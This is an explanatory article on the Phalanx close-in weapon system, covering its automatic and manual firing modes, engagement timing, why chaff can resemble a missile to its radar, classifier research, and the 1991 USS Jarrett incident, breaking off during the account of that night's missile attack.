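# Close-in weapon systems that fire on chaff and other non-threats, and what this implies for autonomous engagement rules

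## What a close-in weapon system does and how little time it has

A close-in weapon system (CIWS, usually pronounced "sea-whiz") is a short-range, radar-directed gun or missile mount that defends a ship against missiles that have passed its other defences. Most large modern warships carry one. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) divides them into gun-based, missile-based and hybrid types. Phalanx, a US-made 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars, is the most numerous, according to the naval reference site NavWeaps. The Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian AK-630 use 30 mm guns, and SeaRAM combines sensors based on those of Phalanx with a launcher for short-range missiles.

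Phalanx can find a target and fire on it without a human order. It can err by firing on an object that is not a threat (a false engagement) or by failing to fire on a real threat in time (a missed threat). A false engagement occurred in February 1991, when the Phalanx aboard the frigate USS Jarrett fired on a decoy cloud from the battleship USS Missouri and hit the battleship. A navy can guard against false engagements by making the gun slower or harder to set off, but this makes a missed threat more likely because the gun has only seconds to work.

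### The firing sequence

GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older Navy fact sheet, lists the functions that Phalanx combines in one mount: search, detection, threat evaluation, acquisition, tracking, firing, target destruction, kill assessment and cease fire. On other ships, separate systems usually share this work. The U.S. Navy's public fact file *MK 15* (2021) states that no other CIWS in service autonomously performs its own search, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. That claim is slightly overstated, since Goalkeeper also runs from surveillance to engagement by itself once its crew has switched it on.

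The sequence begins with a search radar under the white dome on top of the gun. When echoes from one object keep coming back, the computer joins them into a track, a running estimate of the object's position and velocity. It then compares the track with the engagement criteria, which the track must meet before the weapon may fire. The computer checks whether the object is coming closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship if it is not heading straight for it, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum. The operator can change both speed limits within bounds set by the system. NavWeaps reports that in automatic control, the Block 1 version of the gun ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 m.

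All of these tests concern motion, and none establishes what the object is. The published lists of functions also do not include identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Even with IFF, a missing answer would not prove that an object is hostile, since a cloud of decoy material cannot answer either.

Once a track has passed the system's checks, the mount swings towards it, at about 115 degrees per second in the current version, and a second radar takes over, covering a much smaller patch of sky with much greater precision. This tracking radar uses Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency, to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding. The gun then fires at up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. While it fires, the radar tracks both the outgoing rounds and the target, and the computer corrects the aim until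 the rounds meet the target.

During kill assessment, the computer checks whether the target still counts as a threat. If it does not, the gun stops firing and can turn to the next track. The first version fired either continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100 rounds. Block 1 saved ammunition by matching burst length to the type of target, which matters because a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds at the highest rate of fire.

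Rounds that miss can travel well beyond the gun's maximum effective range, which NavWeaps gives as 1,490 m. A round fired at 45 degrees flies about 5,500 m. When the US Army adapted Phalanx to shoot down mortar shells over its bases in Iraq, it chose explosive rounds that destroy themselves in flight, to reduce the danger to civilians and friendly troops underneath. The naval round is a solid tungsten penetrator that does not self-destruct, so a miss could hit a ship several kilometres away in line with the target.

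### Versions of the gun

The Navy installed the first version, Block 0, on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea in 1980. Block 1, installed on the battleship USS Wisconsin in 1988, had a more sensitive search radar and could engage targets diving at steeper angles. Block 1A added the first basic link to a ship's wider self-defence system and a new computer that handled manoeuvring targets better.

Block 1B introduced the infrared camera. The frigate USS Underwood carried it for evaluation in 1999, and USS Taylor put it into operational service in September 2000. According to the gun maker's brochure, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), the camera significantly increases the range at which Phalanx can engage missiles and is used against small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft. It also lets an operator look at a target before firing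 on it. The Phalanx guns in the 1991 Gulf War had no camera, so they depended on radar alone.

Early trials tested whether the radar could pick a missile out of a confusing scene. In 1975 a prototype on a hulk, the former destroyer Alfred A. Cunningham, destroyed every missile fired at it. Two years later, aboard USS Bigelow, a pre-production gun distinguished small missile-like targets against nearby islands under heavy jamming. NavWeaps, which describes both trials, mentions no test against decoy clouds. It also reports an availability of between 72 and 81 per cent for fiscal years 1997 to 1999, from a Navy readiness database. (NavWeaps attributes the figure to Block 1B, which is odd, since that version only reached a ship in 1999.) No rule of engagement can prevent threats from being missed because the gun is out of order.

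### Automatic and manual mode

The crew controls Phalanx from a panel near the mount or another in the combat information centre, the room where officers direct the ship in combat. US Navy sailors learn two primary modes. In automatic mode, the computer program determines which target is a threat and engages it until it is destroyed, without a further human order. In manual mode, the system identifies a threat and recommends firing, but the operator must fire the gun.

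Even in manual mode, the machine searches, tracks and applies the engagement criteria, then gives the operator a recommendation. The operator only decides whether to fire. Writers on autonomous weapons call this a human in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire until a person orders it to. In automatic mode, the weapon can fire by itself, and a sailor who watches it from the panel and can stop it is a human on the loop. Phalanx has a manual override that lets the operator make the gun disengage a target.

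If the operator does nothing because they are distracted, absent or unsure, a gun in manual mode does not fire and a real missile gets through, whereas a gun in automatic mode fires on whatever has passed its tests.

### The time budget

How much a person can contribute in either mode depends on the seconds available, and the ranges that NavWeaps publishes give a rough estimate of that time. The calculation assumes a missile flying at 310 m/s, about nine-tenths of the speed of sound at sea level. The last column doubles that speed to represent a supersonic missile.

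| Distance from the ship | What happens there | Time to impact at 310 m/s | Time to impact at 620 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,100 m | Block 1 ranks the first six threats | 29 s | 15 s |
| 3,600 m | Block 1 engages | 12 s | 6 s |
| 1,490 m | Maximum effective range of the gun | 5 s | 2 s |

The true margin is smaller than the table shows, because the rounds take time to reach the missile. A standard Phalanx round leaves the barrel at 1,113 m/s. Even if it lost no speed, it would take 1.3 seconds to cover 1,490 m, the gun's maximum effective range, and the missile would fly 415 m in that time. For the first rounds to meet the missile at that range, the gun must fire them when the missile is about 1,900 m away, some six seconds from the ship. Early guns also needed up to half a second to spin up to full speed.

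If the recommendation to fire appears at 3,600 m, an operator in manual mode has about five and a half seconds to read it, decide and press the button before he starts to lose effective range. An alert operator who has tracked a single subsonic missile since 9,100 m could probably manage that, but other cases are harder. Against a missile flying at 620 m/s, he has only two seconds. If two missiles come from different directions, he must do all this twice with one gun. A sea-skimming missile also stays below the radar horizon for much of its flight, so he may not get the full eighteen seconds of warning between 9,100 m and 3,600 m if waves or a coastline hide it.

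The crew cannot make up for a slow start by firing longer at the end. For each second of delay, the gun fires 75 fewer rounds and the missile comes 310 m nearer. The wreckage of a missile that breaks up a few hundred metres away can still reach the ship.

Designers let the weapon fire automatically because there is so little time to respond. Kunstmann describes the CIWS as a weapon created for automated responses faster than a human can react. The timing calculations support this for fast, late or multiple attacks, which a last line of defence exists to meet, but they do not show that a person is always too slow.

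The short time available also makes the gun hard to stop. When it is in automatic mode, a supervisor has the same few seconds to notice that the track is wrong and use the override, and even a two-second burst fires 150 rounds.

### USS Gravely and later combat

On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile that had come within a mile of the ship. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, had been attacking shipping in the Red Sea since late 2023. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* cites four US officials for the distance. They also said that American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, and that no ship had needed its CIWS in the campaign until then. A senior defence official confirmed the gun's role to Navy Times for *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile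 of USS Gravely* (2024).

Lendon's follow-up for CNN, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, described the missile as "seconds from impact". At the speed assumed above, the missile would travel a mile in five seconds, a nautical mile in six, and eight miles in about forty.

It is still unclear why the longer-ranged weapons had not stopped the missile, and the official who spoke to Navy Times declined to explain. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank, suggested that the missile may have been a sea-skimmer, which the ship would have detected late. He also thought that Gravely might have fired its five-inch gun and missed. The official did not disclose whether the Phalanx was in automatic mode, so the episode is good evidence that a ship can need the gun at very short notice, but weaker evidence that the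 decision to fire had to be automated.

Later combat use is harder to establish. Army Recognition's *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System Proves Critical Efficiency in Shielding U.S. Warships* dates a Phalanx kill by Gravely to 30 January 2025, but this appears to be the 2024 engagement with the wrong year. TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* reported in January 2025 that the Navy had counted nearly 400 munitions fired in the Red Sea over 15 months, almost all of them missiles and five-inch shells. That count cannot have included Phalanx rounds, since a few seconds of fire would have doubled it, so it does not show how often the gun fired.

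Public accounts of the 2026 fighting with Iran also leave unclear which weapons the ships used. On 7 May, Iranian forces launched missiles, drones and small boats at three American destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the region, reported that no ship was hit but did not name any defensive weapon. Pulse's *US Navy destroys Iranian missile facilities following attack on ships* lists Phalanx among the weapons the ships used, but without official confirmation. Bahtic (2026), in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*, credits the destroyer USS Spruance with shooting down four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment, but does not name the weapon either. Gravely's shot is the only one in this group that an official has attributed to Phalanx.

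### Why a ship launches chaff as well

A ship can destroy an incoming missile with a gun or another weapon, called a hard kill, or deceive it with decoys or jamming, called a soft kill. Crews commonly prepare both together. Altman (2024), in *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, thought the destroyer Gravely had probably used physical decoys and electronic countermeasures as well as its gun.

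Chaff, the oldest of these decoys, is a cloud of thin metallised fibres that gives a missile's radar a false target. Many anti-ship missiles carry a small radar in the nose and steer towards a strong echo in the last part of their flight. The ship launches canisters that burst in the air and spread the fibres into a cloud, which also returns a strong echo. If the missile's radar locks onto the cloud, the missile flies towards it and misses the ship.

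A captain who has launched chaff must keep the gun ready because he does not yet know whether the chaff has worked. The cloud may not divert the missile, or the missile may fly through it and find the ship again. It may also find a different ship, so every ship in the group has reason to keep its own gun ready. By the time the missile's path shows what it is heading for, it may be within the last few kilometres, when, by the calculation above, it is too late to start preparing a second defence.

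A ship has to launch chaff early, so that the cloud can form before the missile's radar settles on the ship, whereas Phalanx can engage only at short range, at the very end of the missile's approach. When the gun starts to engage, the cloud is already in the air and within reach of the gun's own search radar, and its echo can resemble that of a target. The Phalanx versions of 1991 had no link to a ship self-defence system that might have marked the cloud as friendly. News of a chaff launch, from the gun's own ship or a neighbouring one, could affect what the gun did only if the gun's crew acted on it.

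## Why chaff can look like a missile to the gun's radar

A radar sends out short pulses of radio waves and times their echoes to measure an object's distance. The strength of an echo depends on the object's radar cross-section, which is its apparent size to a radar, given as an area. This can differ greatly from its physical size. A chaff fibre is thinner than a human hair, but a million of them return a far stronger echo than a missile does. Because the echo is too strong to dismiss as faint, a gun radar has to reject chaff by its low speed, and this can fail, as it did aboard USS Jarrett in 1991.

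### How a cloud of fibres returns so strong an echo

Manufacturers cut chaff fibres to about half the wavelength of the radio waves the chaff must reflect. A passing radio wave drives an electric current along a metal fibre. At half a wavelength the fibre resonates, meaning that the current builds up strongly and the fibre radiates much of the energy out again.

Balleri and Butters (2024), in *Measurements and analysis of the radar cross section of chaff dipoles*, glued single fibres to a nylon line and measured their echoes between 5 and 11 GHz. The fibres were made of glass, the most common chaff material, 0.02 mm thick with a thin coat of aluminium. A 20.3 mm fibre gave its strongest echo at 6.4 GHz, whereas theory predicted 7.1 GHz. The echo was about a fifth weaker than theory predicts for a half-wave wire, but this difference is within the apparatus's margin of error, so the simple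 theory is good enough for an estimate.

According to Peebles (1983), in *Bistatic Radar Cross Sections of Chaff*, a fibre that resonates at one frequency also resonates at twice and three times that frequency, and a mixture of lengths makes a cloud effective over a wide band. The gun's own radars work at higher frequencies than some of the radars that chaff has to deceive. NavWeaps lists both Phalanx radars as Ku-band (12 to 18 GHz). A fibre 1.78 cm long is half a wavelength at 8.4 GHz and a whole wavelength at 16.9 GHz. If a ship launched such fibres against a missile seeker working at 8.4 GHz, they would also resonate within the band of the ship's own gun radar.

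The textbook estimate for a whole cloud is

σ ≈ 0.15 × N × λ²

where σ is the radar cross-section, N the number of fibres and λ the wavelength. The factor 0.15 is an average over fibres pointing in every direction. A half-wave fibre lying exactly along the wave's electric field has a cross-section of 0.86 λ², but most fibres in a cloud lie at an angle to the field and reflect less. Peebles cites an early analysis that put the average at 0.158 λ² and a later one that gave 0.153 λ² for half-wave fibres and 0.166 λ² for full-wave fibres.

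For a million fibres and a wavelength of 2 cm, the formula gives a cross-section of 0.15 × 1,000,000 × 0.0004, or 60 square metres. A small missile approaching head-on might have a cross-section of 0.1 square metres, a figure assumed here only for comparison. The cloud's echo would then be 600 times as strong as the missile's at the same distance. Because echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, the cloud would return as much power as the missile even from about five times as far away.

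Real clouds reflect less than the formula predicts. Each fibre contributes its full share only when its neighbours are at least two wavelengths away, and Peebles notes that an average spacing of 0.4 wavelengths can halve the cross-section. At a wavelength of 2 cm, a million fibres spaced two wavelengths apart fill a ball about five metres across, so the fibres stop being too crowded early in the cloud's expansion. Until then, according to Balleri and Butters, the cloud's cross-section is roughly the area it presents to the radar. A dense ball two metres across would therefore have a cross-section of about three square metres, still thirty times that assumed for the missile.

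Clumping causes a more lasting loss. Many fibres stick together when the charge throws them out, and a clump reflects less than the same fibres would separately. Balleri and Butters put the share that clumps at about half for one common type of aircraft cartridge. With the same losses, a million fibres from a ship's canister would have a radar cross-section of 30 square metres, or 300 times the missile's. The cloud still looks far larger than the missile after all these corrections, so the radar needs some property other than size to tell the two apart.

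### How the radar filters out slow objects

That property is speed. When an object approaches, the frequency of its echo rises by the Doppler shift

f = 2v/λ

where v is the speed along the line between radar and object. The factor of two appears because each metre of approach shortens the path by a metre on the way out and another on the way back. At a wavelength of 2 cm, a missile approaching at 300 m/s shifts the echo by 30,000 Hz, and chaff drifting towards the ship at 30 m/s shifts it by 3,000 Hz.

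The radar measures this shift by comparing successive pulses. Suppose it sends 10,000 pulses a second. Between two pulses, chaff approaching at 30 m/s comes 3 mm closer, which shortens the round trip by 6 mm, so the echo returns 0.3 of a cycle out of step with the previous one. Echoes from a stationary object stay in step with each other. Coherent processing uses this timing within the wave, called its phase. The processor sorts echoes into filters by how fast their phase changes and discards the filters that hold slow objects. NavWeaps describes the Phalanx search radar as using a digital form of this method, called moving-target indication, and the tracking radar as pulse-Doppler.

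Clutter is the unwanted echo from land, waves and rain, and coherent processing can find a target among clutter thousands of times stronger. The same processing should also reject chaff. Balleri and Butters consider chaff highly susceptible to rejection by Doppler radars and give its falling speed as typically 0.3 m/s. A laboratory drop test, in which many fibres took about half a minute to fall eight metres, supports that speed. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) used the test to check their simulations in *Coupled Aerodynamic–Electromagnetic Modeling for RCS Estimation of Million-Scale Chaff Clouds*. Even chaff's small falling speed hardly appears in the Doppler shift, because the fall is mostly downwards and the radar looks mostly sideways.

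In still air and with an ideal receiver, the filter would therefore remove a cloud of any size. The filter has to weaken the echo from the cloud in the example at least 600-fold to bring it down to the level of the missile's, and considerably more to keep it below the radar's detection threshold.

### What weakens the rejection

Some of the effects that can let a slow object through appear in measurements of Phalanx itself. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which advised the US Navy on the gun's radar, recorded raw signals from the search radar for more than a decade. *Coherent Data Collection Efforts in Support of Phalanx* (Rzemien and Roulette, 1997) describes the results. The recordings were of echoes from land, sea, aircraft, helicopters and boats, not from chaff, so these effects apply to chaff only by inference.

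| Effect | Evidence for Phalanx |
|---|---|
| Receiver saturation by strong echoes | Documented close to land |
| Interference from a second Phalanx on the same ship | Documented in the presence of sea clutter |
| Fast-moving parts on a stationary object | Documented for helicopter blades |
| Ambiguous distance | Documented as a property of the search radar |
| Ambiguous Doppler shift | Inference from general radar theory |
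| Ejection speed of the fibres | Inference from the physics of chaff |
| Wind and ship motion | Inference from the physics of chaff |
| Separate clouds joined into one track | Inference from the way trackers work |

Ejection speed is probably the weakest of these effects. A light fibre that falls at only 0.3 m/s meets so much drag that, even if ejected at 100 m/s, it would lose almost all its speed relative to the air within about a tenth of a second, after travelling about three metres. The closed canister travels faster and further before it bursts, and clumps hold their speed longer than loose fibres. The canister moves away from the launching ship, so it should fail that ship's gun's test for an approaching object, but it may be approaching a neighbouring ship.

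The effect of wind lasts much longer. *Extended Polarimetric Observations of Chaff using the WSR-88D Weather Radar Network* (Kurdzo, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) describes chaff as a tracer of air motion because it often moves with the surrounding air. If a 15 m/s wind carries the cloud towards a ship steaming towards it at 15 m/s (about 29 knots), the distance closes at 30 m/s. A radar can subtract the ship's known motion, but the wind at the cloud's height may differ from the wind at the mast.

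A chaff cloud moving at 30 m/s still has only a tenth of the missile's speed, so a minimum speed well above that would exclude the cloud. But a crew that also has to defend against slower attackers cannot set the minimum that high. The Johns Hopkins tests included an attack boat that could reach 20 m/s and an inflatable that could reach 8 m/s, and chaff in a strong wind can approach faster than either.

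A hovering helicopter poses the same difficulty more acutely. From a few kilometres away it has no approach speed, so the filter discards the echo from its body along with the echo from the sea. But its rotor blades move fast enough to shift part of the echo into the higher filters, where the processor detects it. This is useful because a hovering helicopter may be a threat, but it also means that an object can pass the filter without approaching. Chaff has no rotor, but the helicopter recordings show that Doppler shift depends on the motion of the reflecting surface, which may differ from the motion of the object as a whole.

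The radar can confuse slow objects with fast ones because it samples the phase of an echo only once per pulse. In the example above, the phase of the echo from chaff at 30 m/s shifted by 0.3 of a cycle between pulses. For an object at 330 m/s, it would shift by 3.3 cycles, which the radar cannot distinguish from 0.3 because it cannot detect whole cycles. Designers resolve this by switching between pulse rates. At 12,000 pulses a second instead of 10,000, the shifts are 0.25 of a cycle for the slower object and 2.75 cycles for the faster one, which no longer differ by a whole number of cycles. (These rates are invented for the example and are not those of Phalanx.) NavWeaps reports that the Block 1 version introduced a search radar with several pulse rates. This makes that version less likely to mistake a slow object for a fast one, although the comparison can still go wrong when several objects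 return echoes at once.

A fast pulse rate also makes distance ambiguous. At 10,000 pulses a second, an echo from 20 km away arrives after the next pulse has left, and the radar may place it at 5 km. Rzemien and Roulette describe Phalanx's waveforms as highly ambiguous in range. To map the surrounding land without this error, they had to slow the radar to one pulse every 1.3 milliseconds. A strong echo from a distant cloud could in principle appear at the wrong distance in the same way, though Phalanx's low power limits how far away the cloud could be.

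All these effects concern single detections, but the engagement criteria apply to tracks, which the computer builds by matching new echoes to earlier ones. Suppose one chaff cloud opens, and a second later another opens 300 metres closer to the ship. A computer that attributed both echoes to a single object would calculate a speed of 300 m/s, although neither cloud had moved. A tracker can guard against this by requiring the Doppler shift to agree with the change in position, and by waiting for a third and fourth echo to fall on the same line. But a strict comparison may drop a manoeuvring missile, and waiting uses up part of the twelve seconds that a subsonic missile needs to cover the last 3,600 metres.

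### Sensitivity against false alarms

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments (2026)* gives the usual formal statement of what a detector has to decide. Under one hypothesis the received echo x consists only of clutter c and noise n. Under the other it also contains a target signal s:

H₀: x = c + n

H₁: x = s + c + n

Chaff fits this scheme badly because it poses no threat, which makes it clutter, but is designed to return an echo like a target's.

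To choose between the hypotheses, a radar compares the echo with a threshold. A low threshold detects small, distant missiles but also lets through more noise and clutter. Since the noise varies, radars commonly measure it and set the threshold at a fixed multiple of that level. *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles (2026)* describes the standard method, which averages the echo power in neighbouring cells, the small slices of distance into which the radar divides the signal. This keeps the rate of false alarms constant as long as the neighbouring cells contain only typical noise. A chaff cloud can cause a false detection in its own cell, and it can also hide a missile flying beside it by raising the average, and therefore the threshold, for nearby cells.

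Saturation, by contrast, can make the threshold too low. A receiver saturates when an echo is too strong for its amplifiers to respond in proportion. While it is saturated, the random variations of the noise shrink along with the echoes of small targets, so the radar measures an unusually quiet background and lowers its threshold. When the strong echo ends, the noise returns to normal at once, but the threshold may take longer to recover, so ordinary noise can briefly exceed it.

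Lowering the detection threshold even slightly causes many more false detections. For typical receiver noise, the chance that a single sample exceeds a threshold of T times the average noise power is e⁻ᵀ. With T at 13.8, this happens about once in a million samples. If saturation halves the measured background, the threshold falls to 6.9 times the true average, and noise exceeds it about once in a thousand samples, or a thousand times as often.

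Rzemien and Roulette traced false alarms near land to this mechanism. Their laboratory installed its first recorder next to pre-production versions of the Block 1 radar on a target ship, the former USS Stoddard, off southern California. Echoes from an island about 3.6 km away saturated the receiver in many cells, at roughly 10,000 times the noise level. The land-clutter model in the weapon's specification predicted that land at that distance would not saturate the receiver and that land beyond 32 km would be too faint to register. Later measurements confirmed that the model's estimates of land echoes were at least ten times too low.

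The crews of the test ships saw the false alarms before anyone could explain them. Engineers found the cause, receiver saturation, only when they recorded the signal before any processing. Lowering the receiver's gain would have prevented the saturation but could have hidden small targets. A transmitter's signal contains some noise, which comes back with every echo. When the gain is too low, the noise in a very strong echo rises above the receiver's own noise and masks weaker echoes. The manufacturer therefore set the gain to balance the two effects, which kept the background level constant however strong the clutter was. The Phalanx program also replaced the land-clutter model.

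The sea-clutter model was wrong as well. It assumed that waves produce no spread of Doppler shifts, and it left out sea spikes, which are strong echoes that may come from breaking waves. These spikes reach one to ten square metres, last several seconds and can cause false detections. The radar processor produced more false alarms at sea than its designers had expected. A chaff cloud of 60 square metres is at least six times as large as any of these spikes, so it could plausibly cause false detections too, although a steady drifting cloud may be easier to filter out than a breaking wave.

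Two observations from the Persian Gulf in February 1995 are more relevant to chaff. On a ship with two Phalanx guns, false detections rose sharply when both radars were transmitting, but there were none on one occasion when the sea was glassy. The Johns Hopkins recordings showed that pulses from one gun slightly disturbed the other gun's measurement of the echoes from the waves. Because the two radars kept the same rhythm, the disturbances added up to what looked like a moving target. The glassy sea produced no strong, slow echo to disturb. A small change in pulse timing cured the fault in tests aboard other ships. Chaff also produces a strong, slow echo, and a ship with two guns may well launch it while both are searching, but the recordings contain no such case.

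During the first days of the same trial, the radar's upper beams produced many false alarms at angles where there was no land or sea. The weather was partly cloudy, with small showers and blowing sand. Rzemien and Roulette suggested that the interference between the guns might act on echoes from rain or sand as it did on echoes from waves, and left the matter for later study. If they were right, particles drifting in the air caused these false alarms, and they are the closest thing to chaff in the study.

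The gun does not fire on a detection alone. The object must also form a track and pass the tests of speed and heading. The study does not include a count of engagements, but it shows that engineers misjudged this radar's false-alarm rate several times until they recorded its signals at sea.

The radar is kept so sensitive because its targets' echoes vary in strength. The power of an aircraft's echo can change more than a hundredfold when the aircraft turns by a few degrees, so a threshold set for the average echo misses the weak ones, and a CIWS has no time to wait for a better echo. In the boat tests, the radar detected the small craft adequately, but Rzemien and Roulette warned that the Navy would have to look further into false alarms before it let the gun track surface targets automatically, a mode in which the operator fired the gun.

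### Features that separate chaff from a solid target

A radar echo carries more information than its strength and the average speed of whatever reflected it. Polarisation, the direction in which the wave's electric field oscillates, is the best studied of its other features. A radar that measures polarisation can compare the echoes of horizontally and vertically polarised waves. The result depends on how the chaff fibres lie, which is harder to predict than it might seem.

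Lee and colleagues simulated a million falling fibres of three shapes. Fibres with a simple bend settled flat within seconds, and their horizontal echo became about 200 times as strong as their vertical one. Experiments have typically found a ratio of less than ten. Manufacture and launch leave real fibres slightly twisted as well as bent. When the simulated fibres had a twist of about a tenth of their length as well as a bend, some spiralled down upright and the ratio fell to about three. In the model, this twist changes polarisation from a clear way to a weak way of telling chaff from other objects.

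Measurements of real chaff come mainly from weather radars, whose operators want to remove it from their rain maps. Kurdzo and colleagues collected 267 cases from 71 American radar sites in the first half of 2022, with 2.8 million samples. One measure they examined was how closely the horizontal and vertical echoes vary together. Chaff most often scored about 0.5, while rain usually scores close to 1. Another measure, which combines this similarity with the ratio of the two echoes, also clearly separated most chaff from rain and snow.

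A solid missile on a steady course should also return echoes that vary together more closely than those of a million independent fibres. This is an inference, because the weather radars measured no missiles. They observed chaff at a wavelength of 10 cm, in clouds that aircraft had released in training and that had often drifted for a long time. The fibres of a ship's chaff may be oriented quite differently in the first seconds after launch. NavWeaps's description of the Phalanx radars mentions no measurement of polarisation, so the gun may not have been able to use this difference.

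The spread of speeds within an echo is a second clue. The fibres of a chaff cloud move at slightly different speeds in turbulent air, whereas the body of a missile moves as one. In the weather-radar data the spread was small, rarely above three or four metres per second, and a radar needs enough time on the target to measure it. Rzemien and Roulette report that the Phalanx search beam rests on a small target for less than 10 milliseconds. At a wavelength of 2 cm, that lets the radar separate speeds only if they differ by at least about one metre per second, so a chaff cloud would spread over a few neighbouring Doppler filters at most. Jet aircraft make the clue less reliable because their turning engine parts add Doppler shifts around the echo of the body.

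The radar may not be able to tell a new chaff cloud from a missile by its size. An old cloud can stretch for hundreds of metres, which no missile does, but the cloud that Lee and colleagues simulated started out 20 metres across. The Johns Hopkins recordings divide distance into about 35 cells per kilometre, so each cell is nearly 29 metres long. A 20-metre cloud can fit into a single cell, just as a missile does, and the radar then cannot measure its length. By the time the cloud has grown to fill several cells, the gun may already have started to engage.

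Chaff also slows down abruptly, whereas a missile near its target keeps its speed or even accelerates. A search antenna points in the same direction only once per turn, so it usually finds the loose fibres already drifting. Deceleration is therefore more useful to a tracking radar, which stays on its target. Such a radar should detect within a fraction of a second that the object is approaching no faster than the wind, provided that its beam holds one cloud and does not wander between several. In Phalanx, this second measurement is an important safeguard against a mistake by the search radar.

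### Learned classifiers

No single feature of an echo is enough to identify chaff, so researchers have trained classifiers, programs that learn from many labelled examples how to sort new echoes, to combine many features. Kurdzo and colleagues report that the chaff detector then running on American weather radars was right in about 80 per cent of cases. A new version, trained on their chaff samples and similar data for sea clutter, was right in nearly 95 per cent. It distinguishes chaff from weather and other clutter, which is a different task from distinguishing chaff from a missile.

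*Anti-Chaff Jamming Method of Radar (2025)* reports the highest recent classification accuracy. Its neural network, RA-Net, classifies range profiles, which show how echo strength varies over small steps of distance along the line of sight. The researchers recorded their own chaff echoes in field experiments because too few measurements existed, and RA-Net classified 97.10 per cent of the measured profiles correctly.

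That leaves 29 errors in every thousand profiles. A radar takes many profiles of the same object, but whatever makes a cloud resemble a solid object in one profile will probably still be there in the next. Three wrong answers in a row are therefore probably more common than the one in about 40,000 attempts expected if errors were independent. The overall accuracy also does not show how many errors are chaff taken for a target and how many are a target taken for chaff, which have different consequences for a weapon.

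Earlier work relied more on simulation. *Chaff Jamming Recognition Based on Pulse Doppler Radar* (2023) modelled how a chaff cloud spreads and trained a network to find ships and chaff in images that plot distance against Doppler shift, then tested the network on simulated and measured data. *Chaff jamming recognition and suppression* (2024) trained on a mix of measured and simulated echoes, and criticised existing methods for their limited ability to generalise to new conditions.

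Range profiles also work better for ships than for missiles. A ship fills many slices of distance, and its masts and superstructure form a pattern that a chaff cloud lacks. A missile is only a few metres long, so its profile is much shorter. The 2023 network had to separate ships from chaff, which is the task of an attacker's radar. A gun defending a ship has to separate chaff from a small, fast, close missile, and good results with ships can't be assumed to hold for missiles without new measurements.

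Noise quickly reduces classification accuracy, even on measured data. *基于ARDS-Net双路径融合的实测双极化HRRP非均匀样本舰船识别方法* (2026) tested a network that identifies types of ship from measured range profiles in two polarisations. The network was correct in 91.11 per cent of cases when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, but in only 52.94 per cent when the two were equally strong. A gun radar has to classify a small missile while it is still far away and its echo is weak, so accuracy measured with a strong signal is a poor guide to how well the radar will do this.

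Results on simulated chaff may not hold at sea if the simulation is inaccurate, and there is good reason to doubt its accuracy. A classifier trained on Lee and colleagues' simulated clouds of simply bent fibres would learn that chaff returns 200 times as much horizontal as vertical echo. It could score almost perfectly on more simulated clouds and then fail on real ones, where the ratio is below ten. Simulated twisted fibres match real chaff much better, but the simulation assumed no wind or turbulence. Lee and colleagues recommend simulation because they consider it extremely difficult to measure how a real cloud's echo changes with time, but this difficulty also makes the simulation hard to check.

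Field experiments such as those behind RA-Net are better evidence, but they also have limits. A network trained on data from a few days, one type of chaff and one radar may learn the peculiarities of those days. *AWSPNet (2025)*, which deals with false targets produced by electronic jammers, warns that a network with too little data may memorise its examples instead of learning features that generalise. Testing will not reveal this error if profiles of the same cloud appear in both the training and test data. Kurdzo and colleagues reduced this risk by usually taking only one scan per radar from each chaff release. Even so, they had no independent proof that their samples were chaff. An expert had outlined the chaff by hand using accepted signatures, so the 95 per cent figure measures agreement with expert judgement.

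At sea, there is no expert to label the echoes, so a crew would have no direct sign that the classifier had become less accurate as rain, sea state and the type of chaff changed from day to day. The label-free method of 2026 estimates how well a learned radar detector is performing without needing the correct answers. A navy could use such an estimate to switch the classifier off in unfamiliar conditions, but it would first have to test the estimate on chaff from its own launchers, recorded in its own radar's band.

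## USS Jarrett fires on USS Missouri's chaff, 1991

On 25 February 1991, off the coast of Kuwait, the Phalanx gun of the frigate USS Jarrett fired a short burst at chaff from the battleship USS Missouri. Some of the rounds hit Missouri, but nobody was hurt. Both detailed accounts of the burst include these facts and state that Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode. They give different times of day, and so differ on whether an Iraqi missile was in the air when the gun fired. Neither explains why the gun engaged the chaff.

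### The missile attack before dawn

On the second day of the ground war in Kuwait, the Coalition wanted the Iraqi troops along the coast to expect a landing from the sea, so Missouri shelled the shore while Marine helicopters flew towards it and turned back. Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, puts the start of the shelling at about 12:55 a.m. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, the Navy's official history of the frigate, lists the British destroyer HMS Gloucester and frigate HMS London as protecting Missouri alongside Jarrett.

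At 4:52 a.m. an Iraqi battery at al-Fintas, south of Kuwait City, launched two Silkworms, large anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew of an American A-6 attack aircraft saw and reported both plumes. One missile fell into the sea shortly after launch, according to the ship history and Parken. According to a Navy summary of the war on GulfLINK, the Defense Department's website on Gulf War illnesses, it landed between Missouri and Jarrett.

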